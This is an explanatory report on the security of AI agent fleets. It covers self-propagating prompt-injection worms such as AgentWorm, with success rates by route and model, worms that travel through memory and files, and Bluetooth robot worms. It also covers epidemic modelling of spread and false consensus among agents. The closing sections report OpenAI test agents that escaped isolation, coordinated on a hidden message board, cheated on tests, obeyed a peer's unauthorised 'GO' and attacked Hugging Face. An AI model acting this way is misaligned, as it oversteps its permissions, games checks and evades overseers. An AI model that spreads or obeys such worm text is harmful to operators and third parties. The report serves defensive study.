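### Amodei's botnet forecast

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) quotes his worry that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

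Anthropic's CEO bases his argument on the July attack on Hugging Face. In the passages reproduced in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he points out that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but he believes a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic. He argues that capabilities are growing at an accelerating rate and that other companies, including his own, have had similar but less severe incidents. He gives few details of how a swarm would seize so many different machines and keep control of them.

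Computing power is probably the biggest obstacle. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) reports this objection from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little once it has infected the devices, whereas a swarm needs a model and the computing capacity to run it. The provider of a commercial model can notice the activity and cut it off. No provider can do this with an open model, but the attackers have to pay for the computing. The internet's variety is another obstacle. In *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that the internet has no central switch and no single operating system to compromise.

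LLMjacking partly answers Lee's argument, since the victims pay. But even 175,000 open Ollama servers are a tiny part of the internet, and their owners can close them. Anthropic offered another answer in October, when it tested models with at most 30 billion parameters, which need much less hardware than the largest models. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that these models could do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves to other devices, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it.

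Trend Micro analysed a month of logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini CLI to run a small botnet in March and April 2026. The whole control operation fitted into three text files of about 5 kilobytes, so the criminal could quickly rebuild it after a takedown. This case makes the forecast's claim about a "persistent" botnet easier to believe than its claim about "the entire internet".

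Taken literally, the forecast looks unlikely to come true by September 2027, but a smaller disaster is much more plausible. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The package worms of May and June had already spread through providers of that kind.

### Narrow credentials and separate identities

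An operator can reduce the damage from a stolen credential by restricting what it opens and for how long. A narrow credential allows certain actions on certain data, perhaps only from certain machines and up to a certain amount. A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, and the agent has to obtain a new one. For payments, the most an attacker can take is

L = n × r × t

where n is the number of agents whose credentials the attacker holds, r is the most that one agent may pay per hour without approval, and t is the number of hours until the credentials stop working. If r is $1,000 and the credentials last eight hours, the limit is $8,000 for one worker, $400,000 for a group and $8 million for the fleet. With credentials that last 15 minutes, it falls to $250, $12,500 and $250,000.

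Columbus Post describes a case from the internet company Cloudflare in which attackers had obtained a token for a whole account, with no limit on where or how often they could use it. Investigators saw about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, but Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded.

When each agent has its own name and credentials, instead of a shared key or its owner's login, the operator can see which agent did what and can cut off one without stopping the others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends distinct identities and limited permissions in interim guidance on agents, according to Cunningham (2026) of the security company Darktrace. AppSec Adventures' *LLMjacking* (2026) summarises advice from the security company Kaspersky, which also recommends separate tokens for the model and for the servers that provide tools, so that a stolen token for one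 doesn't give access to the other.

These measures make the whole fleet depend on a new shared service that issues credentials. If each of the 1,000 agents renews its credential every 15 minutes, the service handles 96,000 renewals a day. If it goes down, every agent loses its right to act within 15 minutes. An attacker who controls it can issue any credential they like. The operator also needs to apply the same restrictions to backup agents, which may inherit broader credentials.

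Short credential lifetimes do little against an attacker who controls the machine an agent runs on, because the agent keeps renewing its credential. In the formula, t is then the time until someone notices the attack. Short lifetimes also don't stop a confused deputy, an agent tricked into misusing its access, because the agent is using its own valid credential.

Narrow permissions can help, especially if the operator grants them for one task at a time. The operator might allow an agent to pay one invoice, up to the amount due, to the account already on file. A hidden instruction to pay another account would then fail even if the agent tried to follow it. But a fraudulent invoice from a supplier already on file would still go through if the agent accepted it as genuine.

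Wang and Saxena's experiments with trading agents show that false information alone can be enough for an attack. All three models they tested sold an entire shareholding after reading one fake headline, with no stolen credentials and without exceeding their permissions. Giving each agent a separate identity leaves a similar gap, because a hijacked agent can still send messages to its peers, and each peer that obeys will act with its own valid credentials.

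## Attacks that copy themselves from agent to agent

A hijacked agent can send its peers a message that includes an instruction to pass it on. Malicious software that spreads this way, without anyone steering it, is called a worm. The package worms of May and June 2026 used stolen credentials to copy themselves as code. An agent worm can be ordinary text, because a language model may follow instructions in whatever it reads.

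Such a worm goes through three stages. In the persistence stage, an agent reads the attacker's text and saves it in a place the agent will read again, such as its configuration or memory. In the execution stage, the agent loads the saved text and carries out its harmful part, called the payload. In the propagation stage, the agent copies the text into something another agent reads, where the process repeats. For example, an invoice worker might save an instruction from a malicious invoice, make a wrong payment the next morning and repeat the instruction in its report to the orchestrator. The orchestrator could then pass the instruction to the other 49 workers in the group.

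### Earlier experiments

Researchers have demonstrated self-copying attacks on language models since 2024, and three of these experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Morris II, by Cohen and colleagues, was named after the 1988 Morris worm and targeted email assistants that automatically file incoming mail and search it when drafting replies. An assistant could therefore copy a malicious email into a reply, which the recipient's assistant would then file. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker gained no lasting control over the assistant, and that the attack stopped spreading once the assistant's searches no longer returned the malicious email.

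*Agent Smith* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation with up to a million agents that a single image could spread a jailbreak exponentially. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, passed instructions from one model to the next in a system of cooperating agents. It required the models to communicate directly (*Share-Borne AI Virus*, 2026).

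### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues built AgentWorm in 2026 and ran it against unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. A single message causes the receiving agent to write the worm into its own configuration file. The agent then runs the payload whenever a session starts and adds the worm to its messages in shared channels.

The researchers tried three routes into an agent: a web page, a malicious skill and a direct message asking the agent to copy some text. They combined each route with three payloads, which collected information about the host machine, wasted its computing capacity or fetched further orders from the attacker's server. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. In each trial, the infected agent had up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. A trial counted as a success only if all three stages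 worked.

Overall, 63% of the trials succeeded. The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Persistence | Execution | Propagation | All three stages | All three at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
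| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

The last column shows how much repetition helped the attack. For DeepSeek-V3.2, two more attempts raised the success rate by 24 percentage points. A single refusal therefore gives limited protection if an infected peer can try again.

Skills were the most effective route, with a success rate of 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. GLM-5 resisted most attacks through messages and web pages, but 90% of those through skills succeeded. This is probably because an agent treats setup instructions as a normal part of a skill and follows them to install it.

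Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the worm was still in the configuration file every time. In another 90 trials, they counted how many times it passed from agent to agent, up to a limit of five hops. It averaged 4.8 hops through skills and 4.1 through web pages, and these averages might have been higher without the limit. Direct messages averaged 3.0 hops because each agent reworded the text slightly, until a coordinator's order had become a peer's suggestion. These tests used the study's default model, Minimax-M2.5, which was the most compliant of the five models.

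The researchers adapted the attack from OpenClaw to Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework, where it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. On OpenClaw, 91% of attacks through skills had succeeded against the same model. Hermes scans skills for dangerous commands before installing them, and its scanner blocked every unmodified version of the worm but none of the adapted ones.

The success rates would probably be lower outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread there because real channels carry other messages that compete for an agent's attention, and people reading those channels may notice a strange request to change a configuration file.

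### Asymptomatic carriers and the defences against AgentWorm

With Kimi-K2.5, the worm propagated in 55% of trials, but all three stages succeeded in only 40%. So in roughly 15% of trials, the agent passed the worm on without running the payload. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers, and an operator who looks only for harmful actions would miss them.

Restricting an agent's commands, a common security measure, can produce carriers. OpenClaw has settings that allow only some commands or none. In the defence tests, which used four of the five models, these settings blocked every payload. The worm still persisted in 75% of trials and propagated in 70%, almost as often as without the settings, because an agent can edit its configuration file without running a command. If the operator later relaxed the settings, the payloads would start to work.

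Sandbox isolation stopped all three stages in every trial. It runs the agent's tools in a container and discards the container's files when the session ends, so the worm never reaches the real configuration file. This doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the result as evidence that the worm is "not literally unstoppable". However, the sandbox must be secure, and it also prevents the agent from making lasting, legitimate changes to its configuration.

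Warnings in the agent's instructions worked much less well. General advice to be careful reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%. The most specific warning, which forbade changing configuration files at the request of outsiders, reduced it to 37%. Once the worm is in the configuration file, the model reads it together with the warning, and both appear to come from the model's owner. The model often followed the worm's step-by-step instructions despite the warning.

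Few operators seem to use the effective defence. Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configurations published on GitHub and could read 82 of them. None had the sandbox switched on, and only three restricted commands. Of the 36 files that were backups of users' own configurations, 29 required authentication to reach the agent. Authentication keeps strangers from connecting to the agent but doesn't stop a malicious message in a channel the agent already reads. Published configurations may not be typical, since a careful operator might not publish one, and owners may not have run their agents with the published settings.

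Inconvenience is one reason for weak settings. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, and then lowered the protection.

### Worms that travel through files and memory

An agent worm can also cross from one kind of software to another. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe one that spread over three hops through different open-source frameworks without being adapted to them. To prevent the gradual rewording that weakened AgentWorm's direct messages, they used a language model to find text that kept its effect after other models summarised or paraphrased it. They found that agents complied more often when the framework loaded the infected file as part of the user's request than as background instructions. They report these compliance levels only as "high" and "lower", which makes the worm hard to compare with AgentWorm.

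Zha and Wang model a persistent worm as a sequence in which an agent writes untrusted text to a file, later reads the file back into the model, and then takes a risky action. Their proposed defence marks files that contain untrusted text, restricts when the model may read them again, and removes risky permissions after the agent has had to read outside content. They prove that no worm can persist and spread through files if the system enforces these rules everywhere. The proof depends on accurate marking, and the rules also prevent an agent from moving a free-form summary of an outside document into its trusted memory, even though many users would want it to.

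*Share-Borne AI Virus* describes an attack that spreads between agents that never exchange messages. In its simulated workplaces and households, each person has a private assistant, and people share only documents. One assistant reads a poisoned report, keeps the instruction in its memory and later includes it in a document for a colleague, whose assistant then reads it. In the main version of the attack, assistants also send their documents to a service run by the attacker, which inserts a fresh copy of the instruction.

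*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that in its larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the attack reached 60 to 80% of agents, in chains of up to eight hops. This is the best evidence that newer models are also vulnerable, but the researchers optimised the attack separately for each model and used synthetic documents and workflows. If the operator blocks connections to unknown services, the assistants have to carry the text from memory alone, and it loses detail at each hop. The paper also mentions that Wu and colleagues tried to spread an attack through coding agents and social media posts, but it never reached a second hop.

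A sandbox that discards everything at the end of a session would be a poor fit for these assistants, because their memory is supposed to last. In the invoice fleet, documents could also carry a worm between groups that share no channel.

### The epidemic model

Zhang and colleagues used the SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible) model from epidemiology to estimate how far AgentWorm might spread. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) lists the model's assumptions, which it says apply equally well to computer viruses. Everyone is either susceptible or infected, contact with an infected individual may pass on the infection, and those who recover can catch it again. For an agent, recovery means someone removes the worm without fixing the weakness that let it in.

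Suppose that an infected agent contacts k others in each cycle and infects each with probability a. While almost every other agent is susceptible, one infected agent turns into 1 + ka infected agents after one cycle if nobody removes the worm. Continuous growth at a rate b multiplies the number by e^b per cycle, so

b = ln(1 + ka)

If operators clean a fraction γ of the infected agents per cycle, a fraction 1 − γ remains. The corresponding continuous cleaning rate c satisfies e^(−c) = 1 − γ, which gives

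c = −ln(1 − γ)

Let I be the infected share of all agents. As I rises, more contacts reach agents that already have the worm, so new infections slow down. The infected share changes at the rate

dI/dt = bI(1 − I) − cI

It stops changing when b(1 − I) = c. The infection therefore settles at

I* = 1 − c/b = 1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + ka)

The researchers assumed five contacts per cycle (k = 5) and set a to the overall success rates from their experiment. They also assumed a population of 40,000 agents, which affects how long the worm takes to spread but not the share of agents infected once it levels off.

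| Cleaned per cycle (γ) | Infected share, Minimax-M2.5 (a = 0.84) | Infected share, Kimi-K2.5 (a = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 95% |
| 50% | 58% | 37% |

With 5% cleaning, the most compliant model reaches its final level after about seven or eight cycles.

The reproduction number R is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects before someone cleans it, when all other agents are still susceptible. Here R = b/c. The infection becomes established if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) describes the same threshold for SIS models on networks. With 50% cleaning, R is about 2.4 for Minimax-M2.5 and 1.6 for Kimi-K2.5.

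Zhang and colleagues also use the symbol R₀ for ka, which is 4.2 and 2.0 for these models. But ka counts new infections in one cycle, and an agent may stay infected for many cycles. For example, with k = 1 and a = 0.63, ka is below 1, but if operators clean only 5% per cycle, R is about 9.5 and the infected share levels off at about 90% of agents.

### Whether cleaning alone can stop an outbreak

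Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning can't prevent a large outbreak by itself, and that only architectural controls such as the sandbox can. Their model doesn't support such a general claim. The infection dies out when c is greater than b, which means

1 / (1 − γ) > 1 + ka, or γ > ka / (1 + ka)

With five contacts per cycle, operators would need to clean more than 81% of infected agents per cycle to stop the infection for Minimax-M2.5, and more than 67% for Kimi-K2.5. The researchers tested no rate above 50%. They project that even a 50% rate would end the infection if each agent had one contact per cycle.

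Whether operators can reach 67% or 81% depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the model doesn't specify. The average time an agent stays infected is 1/c, which at these thresholds is 0.91 cycles for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.61 for Minimax-M2.5. If a cycle, in which an agent meets five new peers, lasts a day, operators have on average about 22 and 15 hours to find and clean an infected agent, which people might manage. If it lasts ten minutes, they have about nine and six minutes, and only an automatic system could keep up.

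The formula also assumes continuous cleaning, so that some agents lose the worm before they have met all their peers. Suppose instead that every infected agent reaches its five peers first, and nobody notices the new infections until the next cycle. Cleaning every known case would then still leave ka new infections for each one cleaned, and the worm would keep growing whenever ka is above 1. The researchers' conclusion would be correct in that situation.

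Operators can do better by fixing agents as well as cleaning them. If this makes the agents permanently immune, the spread can be described by the SIR model from epidemiology (susceptible, infected, removed), in which the infection always dies out eventually. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* notes that a high reproduction number can still cause a large outbreak first.

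Protecting some agents in advance also reduces the amount of cleaning needed. If a share v of them run in a sandbox that the worm can't get past, an infected agent causes only ka(1 − v) new infections per cycle. With 50% cleaning, the worm dies out if ka(1 − v) is less than 1. That means sandboxing just over half of the agents for Kimi-K2.5 and just over 76% for Minimax-M2.5. With only 5% cleaning, those shares rise to 97% and 99%.

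### What the model leaves out

The model's infection probability is too low in one respect, because it counts only trials in which all three stages succeeded and so leaves out asymptomatic carriers, which also spread the worm. If we use Kimi-K2.5's propagation rate of 55% instead of the 40%, the infected share at 50% cleaning per cycle rises from 37% to 48%, and the worm dies out only above 73% cleaning per cycle.

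Other assumptions probably exaggerate the spread. The success rates come from a laboratory, and k = 5 is a guess. The model also assumes that any agent can meet any other and that an infected agent has five new contacts per cycle. In practice, an agent may talk to the same few peers every day. Once it has infected them, it has no other agents to infect until someone cleans one of them.

A busy channel can raise the number of contacts well above five. Wang and Saxena estimate from published prompt injection rates that one compromised agent can start an outbreak in a channel with ten readers, even if the readers run the model that resisted injection best in the cited tests. The number of infected agents grows if each message infects, on average, more than one of the ten readers. However, a published injection rate may count a single hijacked action, while a worm spreads only if the reader also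 saves the text and passes it on.

A worm can spread through hubs, or agents with many contacts, even when the average number of contacts suggests that it would die out. In an invoice group, 50 workers communicate only with their orchestrator, so the 51 agents have about two contacts each on average. If an infected agent has a 20% chance of infecting each contact before someone cleans it, an agent with two contacts would infect an average of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 others, and the worm would die out. But an infected orchestrator would infect an average of 49 × 0.2 = 9.8 other workers. Since an infected worker has a 20% chance of infecting the orchestrator, it leads to an average of 0.2 × 9.8 ≈ 2 further infected workers, so the worm grows.

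Network versions of the model account for this by replacing the average number of contacts with the largest eigenvalue of the contact matrix, which gives more weight to well-connected agents. *A Quantum-Compliant Formulation for Network Epidemic Control* (2025) relates the reproduction number to an eigenvalue of this kind. Hubs can also help the defender, because a worm that spreads only through messages can't get from one worker to another if the operator protects the 20 orchestrators.

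Dividing a fleet into cells with separate capacity, credentials and communication limits the total damage. If each invoice group is a cell, a worm that stays in one group can infect at most 50 of the 1,000 workers, however fast it spreads. Some worms may still get out, for instance in a shared document. If each infected group infects m other groups on average and m is below 1, the expected total is at most 1/(1 − m) groups, including the first, or two when m is 0.5. The separation has to include skills, which all 1,000 workers currently install from one repository. Quarantining suspected agents also reduces contact between agents, but the fleet loses their work.

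### Unitree's robots

Machines that are physically near each other can also spread an attack. *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025), published on 20 September 2025, describes a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree use for Wi-Fi setup. The flaw let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot. It affected two four-legged and two humanoid models, which share firmware according to *CVE-2025-35027*, NIST's entry in the US government's vulnerability database. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that all units had the same encryption keys, so the keys from one robot worked on every other.

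Makris and Finisterre call the flaw "completely wormable" because an infected robot could search for others in range and take them over without a person's help. They infer this from how the flaw works. Their published tools attack robots from a computer or a phone, and they don't report a test in which one robot infected another. Unitree said on 29 September that it had finished most of the fixes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

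In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published another Bluetooth attack on one of the humanoid models, the G1. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that a compromised G1 could attack others nearby in this way, but that Laflamme had tested this with only two robots in the same room. Unitree had by then blocked the part of the attack that worked on other people's robots through its cloud service. The firmware problems were harder to fix, and The Hacker News (2026), in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, could not confirm that corrected firmware was available.

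These attacks don't rely on a language model following an instruction, so better-trained models would not prevent them. The number of contacts depends on how many vulnerable robots are within radio range, which could be dozens in a warehouse and none in a private home. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. Turning off Bluetooth removes all the contacts through which this kind of worm could reach a robot.

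## Errors and unsafe behaviour that spread without an outside attacker

A false statement can spread through a fleet like a worm, but it needs no attacker or instruction to copy itself. Agents pass it on because they build on one another's work.

### How a false statement becomes accepted

Suppose an invoice worker misreads an email and notes that a supplier now bills in euros instead of dollars. A second worker reads the note, converts the next invoice accordingly and records the amount as checked. The orchestrator sees that two workers agree and lists the change as confirmed in the group's summary. All 50 workers read it there, and every invoice they process in euros looks like further evidence for the change.

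The second worker's agreement added no information, because that worker never opened the email. If each worker misreads 1% of emails and they read independently, both misread the same email 0.01% of the time. If the second relies on the first, both are wrong 1% of the time. The orchestrator's records may look the same in either case.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a false consensus, which exists when the share of agents that have adopted a false claim stays above a set threshold for several rounds. An agent has adopted the claim if it states the claim as true or if its conclusion depends on the claim. For example, a worker that calculates a payment in euros because of the false claim has adopted it, even if its report never mentions the currency.

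### Chains, stars and fully connected groups

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, everything goes through a hub, such as the orchestrator of an invoice group. In a fully connected group, every agent reads what all the others write. Xie and colleagues describe all three arrangements with one formula. Let s_i be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim, β the probability that one neighbour holding the claim persuades it in a round, and δ the probability that it drops the claim again. In the next round, the probability is

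(1 − δ)s_i + (1 − s_i)[1 − ∏(1 − βs_j)]

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of them persuades it.

To estimate β, the researchers planted a meaningless codeword in groups of five agents and counted how many repeated it. The estimate was 0.92 for the chain, 0.67 for the star and 0.37 for the fully connected group. But in the fully connected group, an agent that reads four others carrying the codeword picks it up with probability 1 − 0.63^4 ≈ 0.84, and the codeword eventually reached 98% of agents.

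The formula also predicts that an error will grow at first if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the contact matrix, as in the network models of worms. This condition gives no warning in a one-way chain, where no message returns to an earlier agent. ρ is then zero, so the condition never holds, yet the codeword reached 92% of agents.

In the main experiment, the researchers seeded one agent's instructions with an error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They did this in six open-source frameworks, with three or four agents per group. In five of the frameworks every agent adopted the error, and in the sixth 89% did. It spread step by step through chains, reached all workers once a hub had adopted it, and reached every agent in fully connected groups within three steps. Making one agent a reviewer didn't reliably stop it.

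This was a severe test because an agent treats its instructions as coming from its owner. When the researchers instead put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it rarely corrupted the final result, though it did in 47% of runs for one combination of framework and task. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it succeeded in over three-quarters of runs in every framework but one. Those messages simulated an attack, but an honest agent can give an error similar authority, as the orchestrator does when it writes "confirmed".

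In the two star frameworks, an error planted in the orchestrator at the hub reached every agent, while an error planted in a worker produced infection rates of only 10% and 16%.

Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder. On average, an intervention at the second step came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at the sixth step came after 3.9. These figures measure how much work someone may have to redo, not how often a late correction fails.

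### When communication corrects errors

Communication can also remove errors if an agent uses it to check another agent's work. Suppose 50 workers each write one line of a report, and each line has a 1% chance of being wrong. If nobody checks the lines, the report has a 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39% chance of containing at least one error. If the orchestrator catches three-quarters of the errors, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9975^50 ≈ 12%.

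*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measures such effects with an error amplification factor, the error rate of a group of agents divided by that of a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites factors of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. Even with a coordinator, splitting up the work led to a higher error rate than using a single agent.

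Chains of agents can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains built from three different models on questions from ten fields. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents may have removed some correct content too.

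The tasks differed, which may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Xie and colleagues. The agents in Jamshidi's chains all received the original question and could compare an earlier answer with what they had learned in training. An agent can't use its training to check whether a particular data source has moved or which currency a supplier uses. More communication probably helps when it adds new evidence or an independent reading, and entrenches an error when agents only repeat what they have read.

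It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that they make it worse, because more capable models write more persuasive explanations and others defer to them. It reports that large models reached almost total consensus with hardly any correction, while small models stayed more independent. In the experiments on stubborn agents described next, however, the smallest model was the easiest to sway.

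### Stubborn agents

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. They gave one agent in each group a wrong answer, presented as its own belief, and told it to keep defending that answer. The researchers treat this agent as an attacker, but a sincere agent that misread an email and was sure of its reading could behave in much the same way.

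They explain the results with a model from sociology. Each agent's final opinion gives a weight ψ to what it hears from others and 1 − ψ to its own starting view. If the hub of a star with N agents never changes its mind, its share of the group's average final opinion is

1/N + (N − 1)ψ/N

The table gives this share for ψ = 0.5 and the shares from the corresponding formulas for other positions, assuming that agents weight all their peers equally. The last column gives the proportion of initially correct answers that the stubborn agent overturned in the experiments.

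| Position of the stubborn agent | Share of final opinion, 6 agents | Share of final opinion, 51 agents | Answers overturned, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 58% | 51% | 65% |
| Member of a fully connected group | 31% | 4% | 33% |
| Worker in a star | 23% | 3% | 24% |

The calculated and measured columns for six agents show different quantities, so their close match is partly luck, but both give the same order. The column for 51 agents corresponds to one invoice group with its orchestrator. A stubborn worker has less influence in a larger group, while a stubborn orchestrator's influence barely changes. Abedini and colleagues saw the same pattern when they increased their groups from four to eight agents.

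Making the other agents more stubborn also protected them, but a group of stubborn agents has trouble agreeing, even on the right answer.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated much larger groups, of 10,000 agents, that had to agree on one of two words. The agents' responses followed probabilities taken from four older models, including GPT-4o. Once a population had settled on a word, some agents began to insist on the other one. In the network with the most pronounced hubs, the median share of insistent agents needed to overturn the convention was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they had the fewest contacts.

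Consensus was often harder to overturn in fully connected populations than in sparse ones. With Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, overturning it took 26 to 29% of agents in a fully connected population, but only 10 to 13% when each agent had four neighbours. With Meta's Llama, the sparse population was harder to overturn for one direction of change. Dense communication could therefore protect a consensus whether it is correct or false. It also made agents settle faster for most of the models. The simulation doesn't directly measure how well agents correct errors, because neither word was true or false.

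### Why quarantine fails when every agent is sincere

An operator has to know which agent to suspect before quarantining it. In the euro example, all 50 workers run approved software, their files match the recorded fingerprints, and each is following its instructions. A detector that looks for agents behaving differently from the rest might flag the one worker that opened the email and still calculates in dollars.

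Once a worker's mistaken claim is in the group's summary, removing that worker doesn't help, because the other workers and any replacement will read the claim there. Removing every worker that adopted the claim would shut down the group. Agents that use the same model may also make the same mistake without exchanging any messages.

The operator therefore has to quarantine the claim. Xie and colleagues built a filter for this that intercepts messages between agents, splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. The filter lets through claims that follow from the record and sends back claims that contradict it, with the evidence. Depending on the setting, it checks none, some or all of the remaining claims against outside sources, and marks those it can't confirm so that they don't enter the record.

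The researchers tested the filter against planted false claims. It kept the final result clean in 89 to 94% of runs, depending on the setting, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them. The 32% overstates how well self-review works, because most of those clean runs involved bare false claims, which seldom succeeded anyway. Against claims presented as policy or a security fix, self-review worked in only about 6% of runs. In a separate test with no defence, about 2% of runs ended with a clean result.

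When the filter detected false claims but did not block them, only 3% of results were clean. Two existing defences that block whole messages or changes of control kept the false claim out of the final result in 76 to 79% of runs, but they were so crude that the result was both clean and usable in only 11 to 16%. The claim filter produced a clean, usable result in 88 to 93% of runs. However, it used 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per safe result as self-review, and took longer.

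The filter's accuracy depends on its sources, and the researchers supplied their own knowledge base. An invoice company would have to give the filter access to the supplier's email or contract. If the filter relied on the group's summary instead, it could confirm the switch to euros and then block the worker that tries to correct it.

Another option is to give more weight to agents with a reliable record. Abedini and colleagues set trust scores using ten questions whose answers they knew. With GPT-5 mini, this cut the stubborn agent's success rate from 19% to 2%. But when that agent answered all ten questions correctly before turning stubborn, its success rate rose to 83%, because the others trusted it. Further checks at random times brought the rate down to 35%. The researchers had an attacker in mind, but a well-meaning agent with one wrong fact would have the same excellent record.

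### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while taking cybersecurity tests. They were meant to work separately and had no permission to communicate or use the internet, but they got past their isolation. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to Passaro and colleagues, and about 700 of the 1,200 agents involved joined the attack. OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

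The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in a shared internal service, asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of the service |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, repairs and rebuilds the service, and resumes the tests |
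| 8 July | Agents have a working message board again |
| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the attack |

The messages often began as one agent's notes to itself. Other agents found them and began using the same place to cooperate. They divided up the work, and some dropped their own tasks to look for access or information that might help the group.

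Agents also took instructions from one another. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems went beyond its task, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the work, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

A false belief kept the attack going. Some agents had read a public description of the test, which said a right answer counted only if it was found in the intended way, and they shared this on the message board. Many agents had already got the answer by cheating, but they thought it wouldn't count, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so continuing the attack gained these agents nothing.

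Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. Others rejected a plan to email the owner of a dataset, or took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data. About 500 agents stayed out of an attack, but not all of them necessarily refused, since some may never have had the opportunity to join.

Rebuilding the service erased the messages, but the agents still had the same reasons to write them, because OpenAI resumed the tests with the same model and many of the same hopeless tasks. The other team had seen signs of the message board in May, but the people leading the response in July didn't know about it. They had therefore dealt with the outage and the security holes behind it without recognising how the agents were cooperating.

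The messages can't explain all of the misbehaviour. Training had rewarded some cheating, and during it the internal model behind most of the attack had become more inclined to cheat and to contact other agents. OpenAI's models had also never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Some agents might therefore have misbehaved without any encouragement from others. OpenAI's account gives no way to separate the two causes.

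### How far the incident applies to deployed fleets

OpenAI had told these agents to break into software and had left out many of the protections its customers get, so the incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary fleet would behave this way. In later tests, adding the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also believes its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are OpenAI's own, and it improved the monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

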